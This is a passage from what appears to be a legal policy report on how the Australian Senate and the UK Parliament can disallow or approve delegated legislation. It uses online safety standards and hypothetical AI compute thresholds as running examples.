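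In May 2021 the government used this power to let ARENA fund five new programs, covering freight, vehicle fuels, industrial energy studies, regional microgrids (small local power networks) and the "Technology Investment Roadmap". The roadmap included carbon capture, clean hydrogen, energy storage, soil carbon and low-emission materials. Much of the newly funded work did not have to involve renewable energy, and the scrutiny committee told the minister that the regulations seemed to go beyond what Parliament had envisaged for the agency. The Greens senator Larissa Waters objected that the regulations would support the fossil fuel industry.

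The regulations took effect on 19 May. They reached the Senate on 15 June, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Australian Renewable Energy Agency Amendment (2020-21 Budget Programs) Regulations 2021* (2021). On 22 June senators voted on two identical disallowance motions together, under a time limit on debate, and defeated them. Later that day the Senate agreed to vote again, following its practice of not letting an accident decide a question. The motions then passed narrowly, according to the Parliament of Australia's bulletin on Senate procedure, and the regulations ended immediately.

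The government made a new version a month later, on 23 July. Environmental Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, asked two barristers, Fiona McLeod and Julian Murphy, whether it was valid. Their advice, Environmental Justice Australia's *Lawfulness or Validity of July 2021 Amendments to the ARENA Regulations* (2021), compared the two lists entry by entry:

| Entry in the May regulations | What the July regulations did | The barristers' view under section 48 |
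|---|---|---|
| Clean hydrogen, energy storage and soil carbon | Repeated them unchanged | Probably barred |
| Carbon capture, with storage or use of the carbon | Kept storage and dropped use | Probably barred |
| Low-emission materials | Limited the entry to aluminium and steel | Probably barred |
| Microgrids using renewable or low-emission technology | Limited the entry to renewable microgrids | Probably barred |
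| Freight energy productivity | Limited truck trials to those using renewable energy | Probably allowed |
| | Moved other parts to a new heading, one of them word for word | Probably barred |

The barristers followed Latham and called Dowsett's reading "plainly wrong". They also advised that the regulations probably exceeded the power in the ARENA Act, whatever the Senate had done. On Dowsett's reading, most of the narrower entries would probably have been valid because their legal effect had changed. But if he had compared the lists entry by entry, even he might have questioned the entries for clean hydrogen, energy storage and soil carbon. In *Perrett*, both sides had asked him to compare the regulations as a whole.

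The advice had no immediate effect. Under section 48, an instrument made in breach of the section has no effect, but a department can keep treating it as law unless a court rules on the question. The July regulations stayed in force, and a Greens motion to disallow them failed on a tied vote, according to RenewEconomy's *Taylor's contentious ARENA regulations survive after tied senate vote*. They lapsed at the Senate's extra sitting on 28 March 2022, when the scrutiny committee's own notice of disallowance reached its time limit.

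A spokesperson for the minister told RenewEconomy that the government had not changed its position and would return to the regulation soon. The government introduced a third version on 2 April that let the agency support "clean energy technologies" more generally. In July a new government replaced that version with regulations on energy efficiency and electrification, according to Asian Power's *ARENA Mandate Expanded to Cover Energy Efficiency, Electrification* (2022).

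Between May 2021 and July 2022, the Senate disallowed the government's regulations twice, but ARENA was without a wider list for only about six weeks, so Starke's 1931 warning still had some force.

If the Senate disallowed a minister's removal of credit scoring from a list of high-risk AI uses, the minister could try a new instrument that exempted credit scoring only for loans below a certain amount, or one that moved the exemption into a definition. On Latham's reading, the law would probably bar the second instrument because it would have the same effect as the disallowed one. Whether it barred the first would depend on how many loans were below the limit.

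### When new evidence supports a rejected rule

The bar could also delay a rule that has become necessary. Suppose the minister lowers the compute threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require A's developer to test it. The Senate disallows the change because the minister has offered little evidence that models of this size are dangerous. Two months later, researchers find that A can help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

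Section 48 has no exception for new evidence or emergencies. Latham held that courts must apply the bar without asking why the house objected, so it would apply even though the minister could now answer the objection. On his reading, the minister would have to get an Act passed, get the Senate's consent or wait another four months. Dowsett's reading would let the minister set a threshold of 4.9 × 10^24 the same day, which is more convenient in an emergency but weakens the Senate's veto.

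The Senate can consent by a simple resolution. It did so in 2018 for an amendment to the Murray–Darling Basin Plan, which limits how much water people can take from Australia's largest river system. The Senate had disallowed the amendment on 14 February. The government later reached an agreement to remake it and introduced a bill to remove the consultation the law would otherwise have required. On 25 June the Senate attached its consent to a motion on that bill. This was the first consent since Parliament rewrote section 48 in 2015 so that a house approves the new instrument instead of rescinding its old vote.

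So the bar doesn't have to stop a rule that the Senate has come to support. But the Senate consented more than four months after the disallowance, which saved the government only about seven weeks of the six-month wait. The government spent most of the delay looking for an agreement before the vote. Senators might agree much faster if there were new evidence about an AI model, or they might disagree about the evidence too.

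The minister would also need the Senate to be sitting. In June 1994 the scrutiny committee had a disallowance motion pending against court rules just before the long winter break, and the court could not safely make corrected rules until the motion ended. The Senate passed a special resolution that let the committee withdraw the motion during the break, while preserving any senator's right to object. Without it, the court might have had to wait for the Senate to return to fix rules that the committee itself wanted changed.

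## Australia: online safety standards that cover generative AI

Australia has no compute threshold yet, but one of its regulators has made a disallowable instrument that binds companies offering generative AI. The eSafety Commissioner is an independent official who enforces the Online Safety Act 2021. On 19 June 2024 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, signed an industry standard, *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024). "Designated internet services" include most websites and apps other than social media, messaging and on-demand video. They also include services that generate images or text, and sites that distribute AI models.

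The standard concerns material that Australian censors would refuse to classify, such as child sexual exploitation, the promotion of terrorism and detailed instruction in violent crime. It does not address models that could help someone attack a power grid. But like a compute threshold or high-risk list, it determines which AI companies have duties and how strict those duties are.

### Which AI services have duties

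The standard puts AI companies into categories according to what their service does:

| Kind of service | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| "High impact" generative AI service | An image generator with weak safeguards | Set and enforce terms of use; detect and remove known child abuse and pro-terror material; deter users from making more; staff a safety team; handle complaints |
| Model distribution platform | A site where users upload and download models | Set terms of use; respond to illegal material; deter its creation; handle complaints |
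| Enterprise service | A company supplying a pre-trained model for other businesses to build into their products | Give the Commissioner documents on request; report new features that affect the generation of extreme material |

Most services outside the fixed categories must assess their own risk before they launch in Australia. High-risk services fall in Tier 1, moderate-risk services in Tier 2 and low-risk services in Tier 3, with fewer duties in the lower-risk tiers. Generative AI services and model platforms can skip this initial assessment because the standard already sets their duties, but they must assess their risk before making a material change that increases it.

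A generative AI service is in the "high impact" category if it lets people produce material with a machine learning model and could generate pornography or content that censors would refuse to classify, unless its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". Model size is irrelevant, so an image generator could be in the category even if Model D, the largest of the four imaginary models and a thousand times its size, was excluded because its developer had good safeguards.

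A test like this should age better than a FLOP threshold because nobody has to amend it when models grow, but fewer amendments also mean fewer chances for Parliament to intervene. Each provider first decides whether its risk is immaterial, and the Commissioner may later disagree. If the Commissioner began to interpret "immaterial" more strictly, dozens of companies could take on new duties without any new instrument for the Senate to disallow.

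### From a rejected code to a binding standard

Under the Online Safety Act, industry normally gets to write the rules first. In April 2022 the eSafety Commissioner asked eight sections of the online industry to draft codes on extreme material. The Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes what followed. The industry bodies submitted drafts that November, the Commissioner told them in February 2023 that the drafts would probably fail, and they submitted drafts again in March. On 31 May 2023 she refused two of the codes, including the one for designated internet services, because they did not provide "appropriate community safeguards".

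That refusal gave her the power to write a standard herself. She consulted on drafts of two standards between 20 November and 21 December 2023, emailed 201 organisations and individuals, and received 51 submissions. The one for designated internet services then took just over six months to go from her signature into force:

| Date in 2024 | Event | Days after registration |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The Commissioner makes the standard | – |
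| 21 June | Registration | 0 |
| 24 June | Tabling in both houses | 3 |
| 13 November | The Commissioner publishes guidance on compliance | 145 |
| 18 November | The disallowance period ends | 150 |
| 22 December | The standard takes effect | 184 |

The date of 18 November comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*.

The standard's text delayed its start by six months, so it took effect 34 days after Parliament's power to disallow it had ended. If it had started the day after registration, as instruments do by default, companies would have had to comply for about five months while the Senate could still disallow it.

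Companies could not wait to see whether Parliament would disallow the standards. The guidance on how to comply came out five days before the disallowance period ended, and any company that needed to build a detection system would have had to start well before then. Existing services got more time for their risk assessments, which were due by 21 June 2025. For the first six months, the Commissioner planned to act only on serious or deliberate breaches, according to AustLII's *Online Content and Services*. Full enforcement therefore began about a year after registration. That delay may be tolerable for rules on known abuse material, but it would be long for a rule about a newly discovered danger in a frontier model.

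### The attempt to disallow the standard

The Federal Register of Legislation's page for the standard (2024) notes that it "has been subject to a Motion to Disallow", but does not name the mover or give the result. The mover must have withdrawn the motion or lost the vote, because the standard is still in force and an unresolved motion would have ended it automatically.

The dates suggest that the notice came from the Senate's scrutiny committee, which often gives notice to gain time while it questions an agency. On the Senate's 2024 calendar, the time for giving notice against an instrument tabled on 24 June ran out in August, so a disallowance period that lasted until 18 November makes sense only if a motion was already pending. The houses also received a supplementary explanatory statement for the standard on 18 November, and the committee most often wants a better explanation before it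 withdraws a notice.

The committee may well have wanted to know more about the consultation. In July 2024 it said that explanatory statements should summarise the outcome of consultation, and it raised the subject with agencies 55 times that year, more often than any other, according to the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation. The Commissioner's original statement gave the number of submissions, but its consultation section did not report what people had asked for or what she had changed as a result.

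The committee does not seem to have considered its concern serious, whatever it was. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Delegated Legislation Monitor 11 of 2024* (2024), published that September, did not discuss the standard among its significant concerns, and neither did the October edition. The committee handles smaller concerns in unpublished letters to agencies. If this reading is right, the one formal challenge to Australia's binding rules on generative AI was about how well the regulator had explained them.

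### Codes that neither house can disallow

The Commissioner accepted codes from the other six sections of the industry. Industry bodies write these codes, and she registers them in a separate register on her own website. Neither house can disallow a registered code, because it is not a legislative instrument. A standard she makes under section 145 of the Act is a legislative instrument, so it goes on the Federal Register and then to both houses.

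The Commissioner can direct a company to comply with a code, and the maximum penalty for a corporation is A$49.5 million, the same as for a standard.

Industry codes can also be quicker to produce than standards. In June 2023 the Commissioner held back a code for search engines because Microsoft and Google had just announced plans to build generative AI into theirs. She gave the industry four weeks to revise it, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. By September she was ready to register a new version with protections against AI-generated abuse material, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* (2023). The standard for designated internet services was registered nearly 13 months after she refused the industry's code. Parliament did not cause the difference, because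 it received the standard only after registration.

If the industry and the regulator disagree, the regulator writes a standard that Parliament can reject, but Parliament has no say over a code they agree on. This is odd, because senators might particularly want to check a rule that the regulated companies wrote and their regulator accepted.

### The Senate's vote against age checks

In 2025 the Senate found that it could do little about a second code for search engines, which was meant to protect children from pornography and other harmful material. The code was due to start on 27 December 2025 and gave search companies until 27 June 2026 to introduce "age assurance" (checking or estimating a person's age) for logged-in users.

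The Senate passed a motion against these checks moved by Senator Ralph Babet of the United Australia Party. Jones's *Creeping Authoritarianism* reported that the Liberals and Nationals, One Nation, the Greens and three other senators supported it, while Labor did not. The motion expressed the Senate's opinion and had no legal effect on the code. On 27 August the Senate also set up a committee inquiry into the code and the new age limit for social media. The committee received 101 submissions and held three hearings. Its report still gave 27 December as the start date, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*.

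The parties that supported Babet's motion held 41 of the 76 Senate seats, not counting the three other senators, and 39 votes are enough to disallow an instrument. If the Commissioner had put the same age checks in a standard, the Senate could probably have disallowed the provision containing them and kept the rest. Some senators might have hesitated, because removing a protection for children is politically riskier than voting for a motion that only expresses an opinion. Greens and conservatives did form the alliance that disallowance requires, but the age checks were not in an instrument that the Senate could disallow.

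### Guidelines that companies treat as rules

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 raised a similar problem with guidelines. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children from having accounts. The Act does not list those steps and leaves the Commissioner to write guidelines about them. She published the guidelines in September 2025.

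Matt Canavan, a National Party senator, had objected to this when the bill was before Parliament in November 2024. The government said the guidelines would not be binding. Canavan replied in *Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan* that platforms facing such large fines were unlikely to depart far from them. He argued that the guidelines would therefore determine how every Australian, including adults, had to prove their age, but neither house could disallow them. He proposed that the minister make them instead, as a disallowable instrument. Parliament passed the bill without this change.

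Canavan was surely right about how companies behave. A platform that follows the regulator's advice can show that it tried to comply, while one that ignores the advice has to persuade a court that its own method was reasonable. But his solution, a legislative instrument, would turn the advice into law, so a platform with a better method could no longer defend that method as reasonable. It would also move the decision from an independent regulator to a politician. Parliament could have avoided the second problem by letting the Commissioner write the guidelines as a disallowable instrument, much as she writes standards.

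### The minister's list of exempt services

The ban also depends on a list that the Minister for Communications keeps. The Act defines an age-restricted platform as a service with a significant purpose of letting people interact socially online and post material. Canavan thought this would cover almost everything from Facebook to newspaper comment sections. Officials told senators that the definition was deliberately broad and that the minister could narrow it by exempting services.

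The minister made the Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules on 29 July 2025, exempting online games and standalone messaging apps, among others. The exemptions determined which companies had to check ages, just as a change to a high-risk list would determine which AI companies had to assess their products.

No senator or member appears to have tried to disallow the exemption rules in 2025. The Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance Alert 2025* (2025) lists notices against instruments on digital identity, naval nuclear safety and housing tax, but none against these rules as of 26 November, two weeks before the ban began.

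One reason may be that disallowance would have had the wrong effect for most of the ban's critics. The list contains exemptions, so striking it out would have extended the ban to messaging apps and games. A senator who thought the ban covered too much could not use disallowance to exempt another service. If a list instead named high-risk AI uses, disallowance would narrow the rules. The Senate could remove a use that the minister had added, but it could not add one that the minister had left out.

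In November 2025 the Commissioner published a separate list of nine services that she considered age-restricted and therefore covered by the ban, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and said she would keep updating it. The list is only her opinion of what the Act means, so a platform could dispute it in court, but the Senate cannot disallow it. A company wanting to know whether it must check ages would probably read this list first.

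In 2026 the government turned to enforcement, and this time it needed an Act. Its bill would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the Commissioner demand information from platforms, app stores and age-checking companies. Maguire (2026), in *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*, reported that the Senate sent the bill to an eight-week inquiry in July, delaying the new powers. Sarah Henderson's *Coalition backs parents and transparency as Labor pushes sweeping new eSafety powers* announced that the opposition would move amendments. The Senate could delay and amend the bill, but it had never been able to amend the minister's list or vote on the guidelines.

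### The same AI threshold in three legal forms

The online safety rules show that a rule's legal form can matter more to Parliament than its importance. The Senate could disallow the 2024 standard but not the search engine code, even though the code seems to have met more opposition there.

Suppose that an Australian AI Act requires outside testing of any model that poses "serious risk", and that the regulator wants to release the developers of models B and C by raising the working threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It might be able to do this in three ways:

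| Where the number is | Who writes it | Can either house disallow the change? | Position of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard | The regulator | Yes | Released, unless a house disallows the change |
| A registered code | The developers' own association, with the regulator's agreement | No | Released once the regulator registers the code |
| Guidelines | The regulator | No | Probably released in practice, though a court could still find that they pose serious risk |

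A regulator might have good reasons to prefer a code or guidelines. If a new training method made a compute threshold of 10^25 operations meaningless, the regulator could correct the figure in guidelines within weeks. It might also want to avoid a hostile Senate, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason had decided the matter. The Online Safety Act limits this choice a little, because the Commissioner generally has to give industry a chance to write a code before she can make a standard. But this requirement favours codes, which Parliament cannot disallow.

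The government's plan of November 2026 would make frontier AI companies comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes. Under the Online Safety Act, a "standard" is a disallowable instrument, but the word can also mean a technical document that a department publishes on its website. If the AI bill allows standards of that kind, the Senate's best chance to control later changes to the threshold will be to amend the bill before it passes.

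## Australia: instruments exempted from disallowance

About one in seven Australian legislative instruments is exempt from disallowance. The government still has to register exempt instruments and send them to both houses, but neither house can vote to end them. Ministers tend to ask for an exemption when they think a rule is too urgent or too technical for a veto, and they could make both arguments about an AI compute threshold.

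### How an instrument becomes exempt

Parliament can exempt an instrument from disallowance in the Act that creates the power to make it. The Act needs only one sentence saying that section 42 of the Legislation Act, which covers disallowance, does not apply to the instrument. The Senate votes on that sentence with the rest of the bill and can remove it.

Section 44 of the Legislation Act provides two other routes to exemption. One is automatic and covers most instruments made for schemes that the federal government runs jointly with the states or territories. An AI Act that created a joint safety regulator with the states might therefore exempt the regulator's thresholds without mentioning disallowance.

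Section 44 also lets the government exempt instruments by regulation. AUSPUBLAW's *Delegated Legislation and Democracy* (2020), an article on a public law blog, objected that this allows the government to exempt its own delegated legislation. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015* (2015), as in force in January 2026, exempts four broad classes of instrument:

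- directions by a minister to any person or body
- instruments about superannuation, other than regulations
- instruments made under the annual Appropriation Acts
- instruments that cannot start until one or both houses approve them

The regulation then lists 30 narrower exemptions, which cover matters as different as tariff concessions, broadcasting standards and rules about the national flag.

For AI, the exemption for ministerial directions could matter most. Suppose an Act requires a regulator to make developers test "dangerous" models, and lets the minister direct the regulator on how to identify them. The minister could direct it to ignore models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and neither house could disallow the direction. The Senate could disallow a standard that contained the figure, but it would have no standard to disallow if the regulator applied the figure case by case.

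The exemptions regulation can itself be disallowed, according to its explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2015). If the government added AI thresholds to the list of exemptions, the Senate could disallow the new item within the usual time. If the Senate did not, every later change to the thresholds would be exempt, including changes far larger than senators had expected.

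### Emergency powers in the pandemic

On 18 March 2020 the Governor-General declared a human biosecurity emergency because of COVID-19. Under section 477 of the Biosecurity Act 2015, the health minister could then impose any requirement he considered necessary to stop the disease entering Australia or spreading there. These requirements overrode any other Australian law, including Acts of Parliament, and anyone who broke one could go to prison for up to five years. A week after the declaration, the minister used the power to stop Australian citizens and permanent residents from leaving the country without permission.

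Neither house could disallow the ban on leaving the country, because the Biosecurity Act exempts such determinations. According to the Australian Citizens Party's *Governing by decree*, the official reason was that they dealt with scientific or technical matters and that the government had to be able to act decisively. The party, a minor one that criticised the exemptions, reported that 45 of 219 early pandemic instruments were exempt, many of them under the Biosecurity Act. Most could therefore still be disallowed, and the exempt share, about 21 per cent, was only slightly higher than the share for all instruments the year before.

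The exemption prevented the Senate from ending the travel ban once it was in force. The need for quick action does not fully explain this, since an instrument can take effect before any senator has seen it, and disallowance would not have delayed the ban. The government had some reason to want the exemption, because a Senate vote could have reopened the border overnight, and the minister would normally have needed the Senate's consent to close it again within six months. But a parliament has particular reason to want control over a rule that overrides Acts and can send people to prison.

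### The inquiry of 2020 and 2021

In 2019, the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation warned that exemptions from disallowance "effectively remove Parliament's control of delegated legislation". Nearly 20 per cent of that year's instruments were exempt, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2021* (2022). On 30 April 2020, the committee, chaired by a Liberal senator from the governing party, decided unanimously to hold an inquiry into exemptions.

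The committee received 30 submissions. In December 2020 it published an interim report on emergencies, with 18 recommendations. Its final report, *Exemption of delegated legislation from parliamentary oversight*, followed in March 2021.

In 2020, 17.4 per cent of instruments were exempt from disallowance, according to the Accountability Round Table's *Accountability Mechanisms*. The group, which campaigns for integrity in government, noted that some exemptions had nothing to do with emergencies. One covered an increase in the federal debt ceiling to A$1.2 trillion, and another the amount of Australian content commercial television had to show. The group worried that a government could change the television rules to suit media companies in return for favourable coverage. A minister could face a similar temptation with a compute threshold, since raising it to 10^26 would save the developers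 of models B and C the cost of testing.

The committee recommended that all future exemptions be in Acts, so that Parliament would have to agree to each one, and that existing exemptions be removed. On 16 June 2021 the Senate adopted the three recommendations addressed to it. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Resolutions relating to oversight of delegated legislation* gives the text. The Senate resolved that delegated legislation should be open to disallowance except in exceptional circumstances, and that it expected to accept claims of such circumstances only "in rare cases". It ordered the Attorney-General to justify every exemption in the regulation by 31 August. It also gave the committee power to examine exempt instruments, which had previously been outside its remit.

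These resolutions did not change the law. The government presented its responses to both reports on 18 November 2021, according to the committee's *Government Response* (2021) page. But neither that government nor the Labor government elected in 2022 gave up the power to exempt instruments by regulation, and the four broad classes remain.

The share of exempt instruments has fallen since the inquiry, to 15 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation examined 1,500 instruments in 2024, of which 221 were exempt. The committee thought that 97 of those exemptions, or 44 per cent, did not meet its expectations. In 2023 the share was lower, at 39 per cent, but the number was slightly higher, at about 108, because more instruments were exempt.

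The committee also found it harder to get answers about exempt instruments. One long instrument came with a one-page explanation that did not discuss its individual provisions, and some ministers were slow to answer the committee's questions. This supports AUSPUBLAW's 2020 point that disallowance is rare, but the threat of it gives governments a reason to fix problems. An exemption removes that threat, so the Senate may lose both its vote on an instrument and a proper explanation of it.

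### Two technical lists

The Poisons Standard and the Defence and Strategic Goods List are both long, technical and important to public safety, but Parliament treats them differently:

| | Poisons Standard | Defence and Strategic Goods List |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Medicines and chemicals, grouped by how strictly to control their supply | Weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, that need an export permit |
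| Who changes it | The head of the health department | The Minister for Defence |
| Can either house disallow a change? | No | Yes |

Section 52D of the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (AustLII) exempts the Poisons Standard from disallowance, but the Act's text gives no reason for the exemption. According to a 2010 explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation, the states, not the federal government, impose controls on selling poisons, and those controls generally depend on a substance's schedule. This is one likely reason for the exemption, because if the Senate could strike out an entry, it might change what a pharmacist in Perth could sell under Western Australian law.

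The standard also changes often. The February 2025 version replaced one from October 2024, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025). The longest path to disallowance takes 36 sitting days, so a version could be replaced before the Senate had finished dealing with it.

Parliament provided other safeguards. Two expert committees, one for medicines and one for chemicals, advise the head of the department on scheduling. Section 52D also lets the head of the department amend the standard in response to an application, so updates do not depend entirely on officials noticing outdated entries. A similar right to apply for a change in a compute threshold would help when a minister leaves an old threshold in place, which disallowance cannot fix.

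The Defence and Strategic Goods List is a closer comparison for AI because it controls computers by their performance. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement, Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) states that the list is subject to disallowance. The 2024 version raised the limit above which a digital computer needs an export permit from 29 to 70 "Weighted TeraFLOPS", a measure of how many trillion operations a computer can perform each second, adjusted for the type of processor. The limit applies to speed, not to total training computation. A machine performing 70 trillion operations a second would need about 4,500 years to reach 10^25 operations.

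The list took effect without trouble on 1 September 2024. The government had registered it on 16 August, and the House received it on 19 August and the Senate on 20 August, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024). The government says that it updates the list about every 12 to 24 months, but the previous version dated from August 2021, a three-year gap that Parliament did not cause.

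The Senate could reject the increase in the computer limit from 29 to 70, but this power was weaker in practice. Most of the list comes from four international groups that coordinate export controls, and Australia consults companies and researchers while those groups are still discussing a change. By the time the Senate could reject the new limit, keeping the old one would have meant departing from an international list.

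The explanatory statement would not have helped senators much either. It describes the effect of the new limit as a "reduction in scope by increasing the controlling parameter", which means little more than that a higher limit covers fewer computers. It does not explain why 70 was the right figure or give the number of exporters who would no longer need a permit. Senators would also have had to find this change in a list of 278, of which 231 were clarifications or editorial changes.

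The Senate also could not easily have restored the old limit of 29, because the minister had replaced the whole list, as the government did with the Medicare table in 2009. Disallowing the 2024 list would have brought back that limit but also removed new controls on quantum computers.

The next update may deal with AI directly. *The DSGL* (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan, 2026), an April 2026 presentation by two officials at the export regulator, listed proposed controls on "Integrated circuits and GPUs with AI applications". GPUs are the chips that do much of the computation in training AI models. Australia would adopt these controls on its own initiative, so the Senate could reject them without departing from an international list. In its *Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2026), Defence Export Controls expected the changes to take effect within 12 to 18 months, possibly as late as October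 2027, and parliamentary review will probably take up none of that time.

### Should an AI compute threshold be exempt?

A minister could argue for exempting a compute threshold on grounds of speed, certainty, scientific content or security. The Senate's scrutiny committee has not ruled on such an exemption, but it generally expects a minister to show exceptional circumstances, and it objects to exempting instruments that override Acts, restrict people's liberties or trigger prison sentences or large fines. The government has said that frontier AI companies will face significant penalties, so the committee would probably object to exempting a threshold that decides which of them have duties.

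The need for speed is a weak reason to exempt a rule from disallowance, as it was for the travel ban, because the possibility of disallowance does not delay a rule's start. New evidence might support a change that the Senate had already rejected. Parliament could allow for that by adding an exception to the six-month bar on remaking disallowed rules, and still keep its veto over the original threshold.

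Developers have a stronger complaint about uncertainty. A company planning a large training run may not know for 36 sitting days whether its model will need testing. The committee would probably answer that a rule with large fines needs more parliamentary control because companies have so much at stake. Parliament could also give companies certainty by delaying the start of a new threshold until the disallowance period ends, as happened with the 2024 online safety standard. That would suit a planned increase from 10^25 to 10^26.

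The Poisons Standard supports the scientific argument for exemption. Senators are no better qualified to judge a training threshold than the proper schedule for a painkiller. But the performance limit for exported computers is just as technical, and it is disallowable. The committee could hardly accept technical content as an exceptional circumstance, because so much delegated legislation is technical that a large part of the law would then be exempt. The comparison with poisons would also be fair only if the AI regulator had something like the health department's expert committees.

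A harder problem arises when a minister lowers the threshold because of secret intelligence about what a model can do, since senators who have not seen the intelligence might vote the change down. The Defence and Strategic Goods List covers missiles and nuclear equipment but is not exempt, which shows that Parliament does not regard a connection with national security as enough for an exemption. The scrutiny committee already holds private briefings with ministers and officials, and a similar briefing could help here, but the other senators would have to trust colleagues who could not tell them what they had heard.

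A bill could also exempt the threshold from disallowance by requiring a parliamentary vote before the threshold takes effect. The fourth class in the exemptions regulation covers such instruments, and the Senate has occasionally amended bills to add such a requirement, according to the Parliament of Australia. Developers would then know the result before they had to comply, and senators would not need to find time for a motion to disallow. But an urgent change would have to wait until the houses were sitting, and if both had to approve it, either could keep the old threshold in force by doing nothing.

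## United Kingdom: the affirmative and negative procedures

The British Parliament often requires a vote before an instrument takes effect, a requirement the Australian Senate has only occasionally added to a bill. Changes to an AI compute threshold could go through this affirmative procedure or the more common negative procedure, and the choice would largely determine what Parliament could do about them.

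### How an Act fixes the procedure

The parent Act, which gives the minister the power to make regulations, states which procedure applies. *Statutory Instruments* (Kelly, 2016), a briefing for MPs, gives the usual wording. The procedure is negative if the regulations are "subject to annulment in pursuance of a resolution of either House", and affirmative if the minister cannot make them until each House has approved a draft.

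No binding rule determines which procedure applies to which power. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary practice, describes three tests that a joint committee suggested in 1973. The tests are whether the power substantially affects an Act, whether it allows taxation, and whether it has some other special importance, such as creating serious criminal offences.

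These tests could treat the same AI threshold differently depending on where Parliament had put it. They favour the affirmative procedure for changing a figure in the Act itself. If the figure is in regulations, changing it looks more like a detail, and the government could more easily propose the negative procedure.

Some Acts require the affirmative procedure only for the first regulations and the negative procedure after that. The 2018 UK Parliament report criticised this arrangement in the Space Industry Bill, because later regulations could make wide changes with very little scrutiny. If a compute threshold were set this way, both Houses would vote on the original 10^25, but neither would have to vote on the increase to 10^26.

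Ministers already have one broad power to update technical rules under the negative procedure. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 lets them update laws inherited from the EU to reflect technological or scientific change, according to *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024) by Matthew England of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament.

### The clock for each procedure

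| Procedure | When the rule takes effect | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | On the date in the instrument, often before the time for objections ends | Opponents, who need a vote in either House within 40 days | The rule stays in force |
| Draft negative | After 40 days, once the minister signs it | Opponents, who need a vote in either House within 40 days | The minister can make the rule |
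| Draft affirmative | After both Houses approve the draft and the minister signs it | The minister, who must ask both Houses for approval | The rule never becomes law |
| Made affirmative | Usually at once | The minister, who needs approval from both Houses, usually within 28 or 40 days | The rule lapses |
| Super-affirmative | After committees have examined a proposal and both Houses have approved a draft | The minister, at both stages | The rule never becomes law |

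For instruments on taxation, only the Commons votes.

The 40 days for a negative instrument start on the day the minister formally presents it to Parliament, or "lays" it. They include weekends but exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or when both Houses are away for more than four days. An instrument laid ten days before a six-week recess would remain open to annulment for nearly 12 weeks.

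By convention, ministers lay a made negative instrument at least 21 days before it takes effect. Between November 2023 and 8 May 2024, they broke the convention for 17 of 291 instruments, by England's count. Two instruments about the proposed sale of the *Telegraph* newspaper took effect before ministers had laid them. A minister who follows the convention can still bring an instrument into force with nearly three weeks left for objections.

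If either House votes to annul a negative instrument, the government must revoke it by an Order in Council, a formal order made by the monarch on ministers' advice. Revocation does not necessarily bring the old rule back, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 cancelling a repeal does not normally revive what it repealed. Australian law, by contrast, has a general rule of revival. The UK government would probably have to make another instrument to restore the 10^25 threshold. If a House instead refuses a draft affirmative instrument, the old threshold continues to apply.

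A draft affirmative instrument has no general deadline. One set of draft regulations took seven weeks to get through the Lords in 2025. The minister laid them on 21 October, peers debated them in committee on 4 December and the House approved them on 9 December, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

In the Commons, a Delegated Legislation Committee normally debates the instrument. The committee is a temporary group of 16 to 18 MPs, chosen in practice by the party whips. It can spend up to 90 minutes on a motion that it has "considered" the instrument. The whole House then votes on approval without further debate.

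The made affirmative procedure is for urgent rules. Ministers used it for the coronavirus lockdowns in England and Wales, according to the Institute for Government's guide *Secondary legislation*. The UK Parliament's *Question on motion to approve the instrument put* describes a rarer version, in which the minister signs the instrument first but it cannot take effect until Parliament approves it.

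Ministers can sometimes choose between the ordinary and urgent procedures. In 2019 the government laid a draft affirmative instrument on 26 June, withdrew it on 5 September before either House had debated it, and replaced it with a made affirmative instrument of the same name. The new instrument became law immediately, and the Houses had until 17 October to approve it, according to the Hansard Society article *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement*. An AI Act that offered both procedures would let a minister lower a threshold overnight after a dangerous discovery, but the minister would also decide what counted as urgent.

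The super-affirmative procedure adds a stage at which Parliament can influence the text. The minister first presents a proposal with an explanation, committees recommend changes, and the minister can revise the proposal before laying a draft for approval. Parliament has created at least 11 versions of this procedure in different Acts. The Law Society of Scotland objected that such procedures can undermine the speed and flexibility that delegation is meant to provide.

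### How a prayer gets a debate

MPs call a motion against a negative instrument a "prayer" because it asks the monarch to annul the instrument. In the Commons, a prayer is an Early Day Motion, which has no fixed date, and the government can decide not to schedule a debate on it.

According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a guide for MPs, a prayer from the official Opposition will probably be debated. One from a backbencher probably won't be unless many other MPs have signed it. An opposition party can also have a prayer debated on one of the days when it chooses the Commons' business.

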